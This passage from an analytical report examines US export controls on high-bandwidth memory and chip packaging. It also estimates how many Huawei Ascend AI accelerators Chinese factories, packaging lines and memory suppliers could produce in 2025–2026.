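The bureau chose bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that a chip designer couldn't avoid the rule by using more small stacks. The memory also doesn't have to follow the JEDEC standard, so a foreign supplier's custom design would count if its bandwidth density were high enough, whatever the supplier called it.

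Most HBM comes from South Korea, but Covington explains that the US foreign direct product rules apply to it too. An exporter needs a licence to send it to China, and the US will normally refuse one if the buyer is a Chinese company. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters didn't have to comply with the HBM part until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent China millions of stacks between those dates.

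#### The exception for packaging

The US created an exception for foreign companies that have chips packaged in China. It covers only HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. By the estimates above, the 910's HBM2 would narrowly qualify and the 910C's HBM2E would not.

The conditions are meant to keep HBM from being diverted on the way. The exporter must be headquartered in the US or certain allied countries and must not have a Chinese parent company. The designer of the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. If the packaging firm is from the US or an approved country, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the designer.

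Any other packaging firm must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the HBM inside. If the count differs by more than 1% from the number of stacks sent, the exporter must resolve the difference before shipping anything more, and report it to the US government within 60 days if it can't. The exception does not cover distributors, or packaging plants inside Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The finished product also cannot be a restricted AI chip unless a separate temporary licence allows it. These provisions would not let SJ Semiconductor package Samsung memory for an Ascend.

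The temporary licence lets non-Chinese companies have some of their products processed in China. Under the 2024 rule, its provisions for HBM expire on 31 December 2026.

#### HBM that is already in a package

HBM packaged with a logic die is exempt from the control only if the package's main function is processing. Faraday's shipments of Samsung memory appear to have relied on this exemption, but a package with a cheap, non-functional logic die can hardly meet that condition.

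The rule's definition of area may have created another gap. For memory in a package, the exporter must use the area of the whole package rather than that of the stack. A single HBM2E stack with 400 GB/s would therefore fall below the limit in any package larger than 200 mm², a square about 14 mm on each side. Read literally, the definition allows this, but it isn't clear that the US government would accept it.

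### Why do packaging firms have to check chips?

The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gave packaging firms a part in checking what a chip is before it is exported. It was a response to the kind of deception that got TSMC's dies to Huawei.

Under a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, the US presumes that any advanced logic chip a foundry or packaging firm wants to export is a restricted AI chip for data centres. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways to overcome this presumption. A chip designer that the US has approved or authorised can vouch for the chip. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip itself outside China, or an approved packaging firm can do so, and whichever firm packages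 it must confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

According to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Administration Regulations for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, the US has published lists of the designers and packaging firms it has vetted and considers unlikely to divert chips. Foundries must report to the US government every quarter on the restricted chips they make. On the day it announced the rule, the US added more companies to the Entity List, including Sophgo, the suspected intermediary for Huawei's dies.

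The rule makes it much harder for a Chinese designer to order advanced dies from TSMC and have an unapproved firm in China package them. It does not affect dies that SMIC makes and SJ Semiconductor packages, because no approved foreign company handles them. For Ascend, the rule therefore restricts the supply of foreign logic dies but not what Chinese packaging lines can do with the dies they receive.

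### Which materials are scarce?

SJ Semiconductor didn't say which materials were in short supply in the first half of 2026, but large organic substrates are the most likely candidate. Liao lists advanced substrates among China's remaining weaknesses, and AI chips need unusually large ones. A 75 mm square substrate for an AI chip has more than four times the area of a 35 mm one for an ordinary processor, and often more layers.

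The core of such a substrate is resin reinforced with glass cloth. The manufacturer adds layers of copper wiring to both sides, separated by sheets of insulation called build-up film. Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the leading makers of large substrates. Chinese companies such as Shennan Circuits have built plants for such substrates but have less experience with the largest sizes.

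Making the substrate in China only partly removes the dependence on foreign suppliers. Most of the world's build-up film comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, dominates the supply of glass cloth that expands very little when heated, which helps keep large packages flat. AI demand made this cloth scarce worldwide in 2025. Chinese companies have developed alternatives to both, but they probably can't yet replace the Japanese products in the largest and most expensive packages.

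China is better placed in the other materials. The table lists some of its suppliers, most of them named by Liao.

| Material | Purpose | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary adhesive | Holds a wafer to its support during thinning | 3M and Brewer Science (US) | Dinglong, PhiChem |
| Underfill | Protects the joints under the dies | Namics and Resonac (Japan) | Darbond, PhiChem |
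| Mould compound | Encloses the dies and limits warpage | Sumitomo Bakelite and Resonac (Japan) | Hysol Huawei Electronics, which is unrelated to Huawei |
| Build-up film | Insulates the layers of a substrate | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Substitutes in development or early use |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Stiffens the core of a substrate | Nittobo (Japan) | Grace Fabric, at an early stage |

A Chinese supplier of underfill may have plenty of experience with phone chips but none with a package that contains eight HBM stacks. Packaging firms have to test a new material under heat, humidity and repeated temperature changes, because a resin that works at first may crack or peel a year later. Liao considers this long approval process the hardest part of the materials business.

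Temporary adhesives are the clearest case of dependence on American materials. 3M or Brewer Science would need a licence to supply SJ Semiconductor with American-made adhesive. This requirement gives SJ Semiconductor a strong reason to approve a Chinese adhesive, even if it performs slightly worse.

### Could tighter controls stop this work?

Epoch AI regards packaging as a relative strength for China, because the country has decades of experience and can still buy most of the tools it needs. It was writing about hybrid bonding, but the argument is stronger for 2.5D packaging, which is older and less demanding. The same machines package chips for phones and cars, so they have many legitimate buyers, and China already has a large stock of them. SJ Semiconductor has been making packages with silicon interposers in volume since 2023, so a ban on new tools now would come too late to keep the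 technology from China.

Patel and colleagues think that better controls could still slow China down, particularly in HBM. They want the US to cover the packaging firms as well as CXMT, since a restricted company can otherwise have a critical step done elsewhere. They also object to the delay between US controls and allied ones. When the US announces a control, Japan and the Netherlands may follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies rush to buy years' worth of equipment in the meantime. CXMT stockpiled tools this way in 2024.

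Controls on the tools that make through-silicon vias would be more useful against HBM than against interposers, which Chinese lines already make. China is still building most of its capacity to stack memory, and each HBM stack needs vias through nearly every layer. Even for HBM, a control would need Japan's cooperation, and it would become less effective as AMEC's machines improved.

Inspection tools may be a better target for US restrictions on 2.5D packaging, although the effect would be gradual. If, for example, poorer inspection held packaging yield at 75% instead of 90%, Huawei would get a sixth fewer working chips from the same number of HBM stacks. That loss matters more while HBM is scarce. But an American ban would push customers towards Chinese toolmakers and Israel's Camtek. Israel would have to agree to restrict Camtek's sales.

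Build-up film and low-expansion glass cloth would probably be the most effective materials to restrict. Very few companies make them, and nearly all of the best products come from one country. Uncured film also keeps for only months, even in cold storage, so Huawei couldn't stockpile several years' supply as it did with dies and memory, though it could stockpile finished substrates.

The decision would be mainly Japan's, however, and a ban would have serious drawbacks. The same film goes into ordinary computer processors, so a broad ban would disrupt many products unrelated to AI. A narrow ban would require Japan to trace film through substrate makers to a particular chip. China could also retaliate, as it has before by restricting exports of rare earths and magnets. And a ban would give Chinese substrate makers a reason to accept domestic film they would otherwise reject.

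## How many Ascend packages could Chinese lines assemble?

SJ Semiconductor's main expansion project could start roughly 2.7 to 3.1 million packages the size of a 910C a year, if the company completed it and used all of it for Ascend. If Huawei got half of that capacity and 20 to 25% of the packages failed, the project would produce about 1.0 to 1.2 million working packages a year. These figures are calculations. SJ Semiconductor has published the number of wafers the project will handle, but Ascend's interposer size, Huawei's share and the packaging yield are estimates or assumptions.

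### How many interposers fit on a wafer?

A common formula estimates how many rectangular pieces a factory can cut from a round wafer:

N = πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here r is the wafer's radius (150 mm), d is its diameter (300 mm) and A is the area of one piece in mm². The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one piece, and the second subtracts the incomplete pieces around the edge. For an interposer of 1,400 mm², the first term is 50.5 and the second is 17.8, so about 32 whole interposers fit.

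The table applies the formula to several Ascend packages. The 910C has two rows because it probably contains two separate modules but might have one large interposer.

| Package | Assumed interposers | Interposers per wafer | Packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | One of 1,400 mm² | 32 | 32 |
| 910C, two modules | Two of 1,400 mm² | 32 | 16 |
| 910C, one shared interposer | One of 2,500 mm² | 14 | 14 |
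| 950DT | One of 2,000 mm² | 20 | 20 |

The real interposer areas aren't public, so each assumed area is the area of the silicon the interposer has to carry, plus an allowance for gaps between the dies and a margin around them. One of the 910C's compute dies and its four memory stacks cover about 1,050 mm², and the whole package has twice that.

The number of packages per wafer depends heavily on this allowance. If Huawei's designers needed only 1,100 mm² for each module, 44 interposers would fit on a wafer, enough for 22 packages instead of 16.

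The formula is also less reliable for interposers this large and probably underestimates how many fit on a wafer. If a 2,500 mm² interposer is a square 50 mm on each side, a 300 mm wafer can hold 21 of them in a five-by-five grid without the four corners, with about 4 mm to spare at the edge. The formula gives 14. For square interposers of 1,400 mm², a similar layout holds 37 instead of 32, enough for 18 packages.

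Real interposers are unlikely to be perfectly square, and the factory needs some space for alignment marks and test patterns. Some interposers will also be defective, although the manufacturer can find many of these before placing any dies. The formula's 14 to 16 packages per wafer is therefore a cautious starting point, and the true number could be a third higher.

### What would 16,000 wafers a month produce?

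SJ Semiconductor's main listing project will add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging, or 192,000 a year. That is enough to start about 2.7 million 910Cs a year at 14 packages per wafer, or about 3.1 million at 16. The tighter layouts of square interposers would raise the range to 3.5 to 4.0 million.

Some of these wafers will instead go to a type of stacked phone package whose main user is Apple. SJ Semiconductor began making its own version in volume in May 2025 and plans to use the project to make more, according to the Huajin Securities broker report *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (李, 2026).

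The company's figure doesn't separate wafers for phone packages from those for 2.5D. An earlier note from the broker Kaiyuan Securities, drawing on an announcement by the local development zone, labels all 16,000 wafers "3DPKG". The label seems to be a general name for packages with several dies, since later descriptions of the project include 2.5D. But it is a reason not to assume the project is mainly for AI accelerators.

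It also isn't clear what the company counts as one wafer. In a 2.5D package with a silicon interposer, the dies go onto the interposer wafer, so one wafer of capacity could reasonably mean one wafer of interposers. A stacked phone package may have no interposer, and its "wafer" is a disc of resin with dies embedded in it. A package with silicon bridges needs a moulded wafer for the modules and another wafer for the bridges. Some of these products take much more machine time than others, so a plant that can process 16,000 wafers of one kind may process fewer of another.

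The project's other main part, bumping capacity for 80,000 wafers a month, is unlikely to limit Ascend production. Using all 16,000 packaging wafers for two-module 910Cs would take about 512,000 compute dies a month. Each logic wafer holds about 80 of these dies. Even if only a third of the dies worked, SJ Semiconductor would need to bump only about 19,000 logic wafers a month. The interposers need bumps too, on both sides, but the company would still have spare capacity.

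The project has a three-year investment period, according to 李, but SJ Semiconductor seems to have started well before its 2026 stock market listing. 陈 and 李 note that Jiangsu province put the project on its list of major projects in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Some of the 16,000 wafers of capacity may therefore already be in use. In its half-year report, SJ Semiconductor says the projects funded by the listing are going ahead as planned, but warns that it may not find enough customers to fill the new capacity.

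Huawei's share of the new capacity is also unknown. SJ Semiconductor's largest customer, very likely Huawei, bought at least 54% of SJ's multi-die packaging in the first half of 2025. It is therefore reasonable to assume that Huawei will get half of the new capacity, though Hygon, Moore Threads and others intend to order more from SJ.

### How much capacity do Chinese lines have now?

The public summaries of SJ Semiconductor's prospectus give the capacity the company plans to add but not its existing capacity. One way to estimate a minimum is to start from the number of Ascends Huawei shipped, since someone must have packaged them.

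Patel and colleagues put 2025 shipments at 805,000 units, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest presumably 910Bs. At 16 910C or 32 910B interposers per wafer, these chips needed about 45,600 wafers. If 80% of packages worked, the lines had to start about 57,000 wafers, or roughly 4,700 a month. With the tighter layout, they had to start about 4,200 a month.

Chinese lines therefore probably processed between 4,000 and 5,000 interposer wafers a month for Ascend in 2025. This includes any work by firms other than SJ Semiconductor and excludes work for other customers. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the shipment figures, but Epoch AI has a very similar total for the year, 800,000 units. It also assumes that the chips shipped in 2025 were packaged that year, although some may have been packaged in late 2024.

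If the estimate is about right, the new project's 16,000 wafers a month are more than three times what Ascend used in 2025.

There is little sign that the volume of 2.5D work grew much in the first half of 2026. SJ Semiconductor's multi-die revenue rose by only 2.6%, while Huawei was preparing to ship far more Ascends. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million units in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The shortage of materials may explain some of the difference, and volume could also have grown while prices fell. But one would also expect flat revenue if the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, has no HBM and needs a much simpler package.

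Other Chinese firms probably add little to the total for now. They had about 15% of mainland China's 2.5D revenue in 2024, so if they charged similar prices, their output was less than a fifth of SJ Semiconductor's. None has published an interposer wafer figure that would allow a better estimate.

### How many packages fail?

Packaging yield falls quickly as the number of dies grows, because one bad joint can ruin the whole package. A 910C needs ten placements, for two compute dies and eight memory stacks. If each placement succeeds 98% of the time, all ten succeed in 82% of packages (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 99.5% per placement, that share rises to 95%.

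Building the 910C from two modules would reduce this effect. Each module needs only five placements, so at a 98% success rate per placement, about 90% of modules would work. An assembler that starts 200 modules and tests them would have about 181 good ones, enough for 90 packages. If it placed the same dies on 100 shared interposers, it would get 82 packages. Both figures exclude failures from soldering the modules to the substrate.

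Two figures are available for the 910C's packaging yield, and neither comes from the company that packages it. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that about 75% of the chips survive packaging, which apparently came from industry sources who spoke to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in 2025. Epoch AI assumes 80% in its model of Huawei's production.

The figures are close, but they may not be independent, because Epoch AI could have started from the 75% claim and allowed for some improvement. The claim is also ambiguous, because "chips" could mean finished packages or the individual dies that went into them.

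Patel and colleagues assume that Chinese packaging yields are lower than those of TSMC, ASE and Amkor, but give no number in their public text. They don't always apply this assumption. For example, they calculate that 13 million HBM stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs by dividing 13 million by the eight stacks in each 910C, which leaves out packaging losses. If the packaging yield were 80% and memory couldn't be recovered from failed packages, the same stacks would be enough for 1.3 million.

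TSMC's yield is far higher, at above 98% on 5.5-reticle packages, which are about twice as large as a 910C on a single interposer. Intel's yield has passed 90% with a recent version of its silicon bridges. These figures may cover different steps, and companies have a reason to publish flattering ones, but the gap is too large for different definitions alone to explain.

The gap looks even larger per placement. If all the losses came from ten placements, a yield of 75% would mean about one placement in 35 fails. At 80%, it would be one in 45, and at 98%, about one in 500. Some packages fail because of warpage, cracks or a bad joint to the substrate instead, but the comparison still gives an idea of how much more consistent a Chinese line would have to become to match TSMC.

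SJ Semiconductor is working to improve yields. One current research project, with a budget of about RMB 10 million, aims to reduce defects caused by contamination and stress. Another aims to improve the probes and equipment for testing 2.5D packages, including chips that use more than 1,000 watts. Yields also tend to rise with volume, so the 910C's current yield may well be above 80%.

At the planned capacity of 16,000 wafers a month, Chinese lines would start 2.7 to 3.1 million packages a year and, with yields of 75 to 80%, finish 2.0 to 2.5 million. Half that capacity would produce the 1.0 to 1.2 million mentioned at the start of this section.

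### Does SJ Semiconductor's revenue fit these numbers?

SJ Semiconductor's revenue offers a rough check on whether it could have packaged most Ascends. The company earned RMB 2.08 billion from multi-die packaging in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, mostly 910Bs. Dividing the revenue by the shipments gives about RMB 4,100 per chip, or roughly $570.

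That amount is high but possible. 华尔街见闻 reports that a silicon interposer costs more than $100 and makes up over half the cost of a package, which suggests a total of perhaps $200. But SJ Semiconductor cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that CoWoS and the related tests cost nearly as much as making the logic dies for a leading AI chip. By that standard, several hundred dollars would be normal.

A lower figure comes from SJ Semiconductor's revenue from its largest customer, which must have spent at least RMB 830 million on multi-die packaging in 2024. If that customer was Huawei and all of the money was for Ascend, the minimum price was about RMB 1,600 ($230) per chip. The real price is probably between RMB 1,600 and 4,100.

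A result in the hundreds of dollars per chip means that the revenue and the shipment estimate are compatible. A result of RMB 200 would have meant that SJ Semiconductor couldn't have packaged most of Huawei's accelerators, while RMB 40,000 would have meant that most of the revenue came from something else.

It can't show much more than that, because the revenue includes work for other customers and possibly server processors, and the number of Ascends is an estimate. Another firm may have packaged some of them. SJ Semiconductor may also have been paid in one year for chips that Huawei shipped in the next. Phone packages distort the 2024 comparison less, because the company's stacked version didn't enter volume production until 2025.

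SJ Semiconductor earned RMB 1.78 billion from multi-die packaging in the first half of 2025. 李 gives total revenue of RMB 6.52 billion for the year, so the second half was only a little better than the first, and multi-die revenue for the whole year was probably about RMB 3.6 billion. By the same calculation as for 2024, that is about RMB 4,400 for each of the 805,000 Ascends, only slightly more than the year before. This is slightly odd because most of the Ascends in 2025 were 910Cs, which should cost about twice as much to package if they contain two modules.

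The change is clearer per module than per chip. Huawei's 2025 shipments contained about 1.46 million modules, so SJ Semiconductor earned roughly RMB 2,400 to 2,500 for each. In 2024 it earned between RMB 2,700 and 4,100, depending on how many of the chips were 910Cs. The company may have lowered its prices as volumes grew, Huawei may have given some of the work to another firm, or the shipment estimate for one of the years may be wrong. All three explanations are plausible, and the accounts don't show which is correct.

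### How does this compare with TSMC?

When complete, SJ Semiconductor's main project will have more capacity than TSMC had for CoWoS in 2022, but only about an eighth of what TSMC expects to have in 2026. The table takes its TSMC figures from 华尔街见闻 and its 2025 Ascend figure from the estimate above.

| Capacity or use | Wafers a month |
|---|---|
| Ascend packaging in China, 2025 | About 4,000 to 5,000 |
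| TSMC, 2022 | About 10,000 |
| SJ Semiconductor's main project, when complete | 16,000 |
| TSMC, 2025 | Nearly 70,000 |
| TSMC, 2026 | 120,000 to 140,000 |

The project's 192,000 wafers a year would be more than AMD's expected demand of 130,000 in 2026, but less than Broadcom's 300,000 and about a quarter of Nvidia's 780,000. Morgan Stanley estimates total demand from major customers at about 1.38 million wafers that year, and UBS has a similar estimate.

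A wafer count can also overstate the number of finished accelerators. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, or about 7.6 for each of its 780,000 wafers. The formula gives about 12 per wafer for a package at the 3.3-reticle limit of CoWoS-S. Some of Nvidia's newer packages exceed that limit. More than 100,000 of the wafers go to its Vera server processors, and others go to network chips. Nvidia's output is also growing quickly, so many wafers that enter the line in 2026 will become finished products only in 2027. A Chinese line would have similar gaps between wafers started and accelerators shipped, especially while it is expanding.

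TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 10,000 wafers a month to nearly 70,000 in three years, with long experience of CoWoS and easy access to foreign tools. Even TSMC has to wait at least seven to nine months for equipment, and bonding and inspection machines can take more than a year. SJ Semiconductor, by contrast, has to obtain licences for some of the same machines or find substitutes. It could probably add 16,000 wafers a month within a few years, but it would struggle to add that much again at short notice.

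## How many logic dies and memory stacks can Huawei obtain?

Chinese factories can probably make enough compute dies for roughly 0.7 to 1.7 million Ascend 950s a year. HBM is much scarcer. In 2026 most of Huawei's HBM came from a stockpile of foreign-made memory that has now almost run out. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, was only beginning limited production of HBM3E late in the year.

The 950DT has two compute dies that are smaller than the 910C's, and it needs four memory stacks instead of eight, according to Huawei documentation that Epoch AI consulted.

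### What is left of the TSMC dies?

Huawei's stock of more than 2.9 million TSMC dies cost roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026.

That timing fits estimates of Huawei's shipments. A 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two, so the 1.3 million Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2.0 million dies. If 20% of packages failed, Huawei used about 2.5 million. At the same failure rate, the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would take another 1.1 million. The total is about 600,000 more than TSMC supplied, so at least that many must come from SMIC.

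SMIC has probably made more than that minimum, so Huawei may still have some TSMC dies in storage. Those dies are of little use without older HBM, because the 950 uses a different compute die.

### How many advanced wafers can SMIC make?

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at its 7 nm-class and more advanced nodes by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative.

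In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gave a much lower figure. Two people told the newspaper that China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* gives these as monthly figures.

Part of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues estimated capacity, while Nikkei Asia's sources spoke of output, which rises only months after new machines arrive. This difference could explain the whole gap only if a factory were running at less than half its capacity, which seems unlikely when so many customers want the wafers.

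Evidence from later in 2026 points to a shortage but doesn't show how large it is. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Most of SMIC's wafers use older processes, though, so the company-wide figure is weak evidence about 7 nm. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand, but a memory shortage could be the reason.

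SMIC's advanced output in late 2026 is therefore probably between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month, and more likely in the lower half of that range.

Huawei has to share these wafers with other chip designers. According to Nikkei Asia, central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, and they favour Huawei most, followed by Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer. Cambricon is aiming for about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* names SMIC's low yields and limited HBM as the main threats to that plan.

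New capacity also takes months to yield accelerators. JP Morgan analysts estimate that SMIC needs about six months to finish a wafer and that packaging takes another two, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC needs only 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer. By JP Morgan's estimate, SMIC must have started a wafer by about the end of April 2026 for its dies to be in finished Ascends by December. Any production lines that SMIC added in the second half of 2026 will not affect Ascend output until 2027.

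### How much do smaller dies help?

The number of usable dies on each wafer matters as much as the number of wafers. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. Under the simple yield formula e^(−AD), where A is the die area, that implies a defect density D of 0.26 per square centimetre (−ln 0.7 ÷ 1.37). The table applies the same density to the Ascend dies and allows for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

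| Die | Area | Whole dies per wafer | Share without defects | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 compute die | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C compute die | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

One wafer therefore provides the compute dies for about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Most of the difference comes from the 950's higher yield, though the 950 also has only 60% as much compute silicon as the 910C.

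The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests that the 950's weaker specifications could mean SMIC is struggling to make powerful AI chips in volume, which fits Epoch AI's explanation for the smaller die.

The 70% is an assumption, and the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may have more defects. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, only 14% of the 400 mm² dies would be free of defects. But defects tend to cluster in real factories, so more large dies are free of them than this formula predicts.

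Huawei can also use some dies with defects. The 910C's compute die seems to have one spare core. Suppose that cores take up half of the die's area and that a defect anywhere else makes the die useless. A die then works if it has at most one defect in the cores and none elsewhere, which raises the yield from 18% to about 33%.

The 950DT can tolerate more faulty cores. Its full version has 36 working cores and its cheapest has 28, so each of its two dies could have up to four faulty cores. Under the same assumption, about 59% of dies would be usable in at least the cheapest version, compared with 35% that are perfect. The share of the die that cores occupy isn't public, so these yields are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Selling partly defective dies could increase the number Huawei gets from a wafer by about 70%, but many of the extra chips would be slower.

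### How many Ascends' worth of logic is that?

Patel and colleagues are the most optimistic about the supply of logic dies. They calculate that with unlimited HBM, China could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. This would take all of the 60,000 wafers a month in their capacity forecast if the yield were 18%, and half of them if it were 35%. Their production figure is best treated as an upper limit, because SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors and serve other customers.

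Their article also claims that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies every month, which can't be right for the 910C. That many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm², before any are lost to defects. 3DTested's version, that 20,000 wafers a month would allow several million chips a year, is more plausible.

JP Morgan's forecast is far lower. According to 3DTested, the bank expected Chinese factories to make 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. The bank counts dies in units of 700 mm² and seems to count them when their wafers start production, so the finished chips would arrive some months later.

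It isn't clear how the bank would convert these units into 950s. By area alone, the 2026 forecast covers about 700,000 to 750,000 of them. But at the yields in the table, making 825,000 good dies of 700 mm² takes about 5,600 wafers a month, and the same wafers would provide enough 400 mm² dies for 1.7 million 950s. If the N+3 process has 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the number of 950s falls to about 650,000. These calculations give the range of 0.7 to 1.7 million at the start of this section, which leaves out packaging losses and the chips that Huawei could save by switching off faulty cores.

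An allocation of 5,600 wafers a month for Ascends is plausible even if total output is as low as Nikkei Asia's figure of "fewer than 20,000" a month. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If it needs 30 million Kirin processors a year, they would take about 7,800 wafers a month at 321 good dies per wafer. Phones and Ascends together would use about 13,400 wafers a month, leaving some for Cambricon and others.

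US officials have given the lowest estimates. In June 2025, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar figure for China's advanced chips. TrendForce contrasted his figure with a Wall Street Journal report of more than 800,000 Ascends, a number close to later estimates from Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI.

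The officials' figure makes more sense as an estimate of what Huawei could make without TSMC's dies. JP Morgan's figure of 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies would be enough for 300,000 to 325,000 910Cs, or about 240,000 to 260,000 if 20% failed in packaging. Kessler may have meant something like this, but the public account doesn't include his method.

Kessler and Lutnick have not published an update for 2026. In testimony to the US Senate that June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year. Epoch AI calculates that a B300 can do 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as an Ascend 950, so the estimate corresponds to roughly 420,000 to 1.1 million 950s, well above the officials' figure for 2025.

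### Could other factories make the dies?

Huawei has spent heavily on its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They mention reports that its factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

Huawei's factories don't seem to supply Ascend dies in volume, and there is no public evidence that they do. The newest Ascends came from SMIC. According to Nikkei Asia, one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, was running pilot lines for development and testing in early 2026, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Huawei's factories may have begun to make some advanced chips since then.

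Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, may add capacity sooner. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong would be making several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei has given it some technical help. If Hua Hong used 3,000 wafers a month for Ascend 950 dies and matched the yields in the table, it would make enough dies for about 900,000 chips a year. A new line would almost certainly start with lower yields, and SMIC's eight-month delay suggests that few of Hua Hong's dies would reach finished accelerators before the middle of 2027.

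### How much foreign HBM does Huawei have left?

Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the roughly 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China acquired before US controls took full effect, including 7 million in the last month, according to Patel and colleagues. In theory, the 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

Huawei couldn't make that many, because it didn't get every stack and had already used some of them in 910Bs. Epoch AI estimates what was left at the beginning of 2026:

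- It assumes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.
- From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei used them in about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight.
- These chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but with a packaging yield of 80% Huawei would have used up 7.6 million.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for about 280,000 working 910Cs.

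Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs because it believes smuggled memory replaced some of the stock during 2025. On this estimate of 430,000 in total, the stock runs out in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run short of foreign HBM slightly earlier, by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of smuggled HBM is very uncertain. It looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies that allegedly helped move Samsung's memory into China, and converted the extra revenue into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. By this method, smuggled HBM would also support about 80,000 950DTs in 2026. But revenue can rise for other reasons, and Patel and colleagues believed that this particular trade had stopped in 2025.

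Some smuggling clearly continues. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, October 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. Huawei and three of its Chinese rivals had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% as memory became more expensive. Companies would be unlikely to pay so much for HBM if they still had large stocks.

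### How much HBM does CXMT make?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. The 950DT needs only four stacks, so the same number would be enough for up to 500,000 of those before packaging losses.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM: 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allows five months between the start of a wafer and a finished accelerator, and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. It also assumes that XMC, whose actual output isn't public, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Under these assumptions, Chinese HBM would be enough for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026.

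News from the second half of the year suggests this was too optimistic. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, in which a manufacturer runs wafers before fully proving the process, and puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest. At the end of October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to start limited production within two months.

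Stacks that CXMT makes in November or December 2026 will mostly go into accelerators that Huawei finishes in 2027. For 2026, Huawei would have had to rely on the small batches made since August, on smuggled stacks or on an older kind of HBM from CXMT. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, forecast that CXMT would produce HBM3 by the end of 2026, but no one has published a figure for that output. So Chinese HBM was probably enough for far fewer than 240,000 950DTs in 2026.

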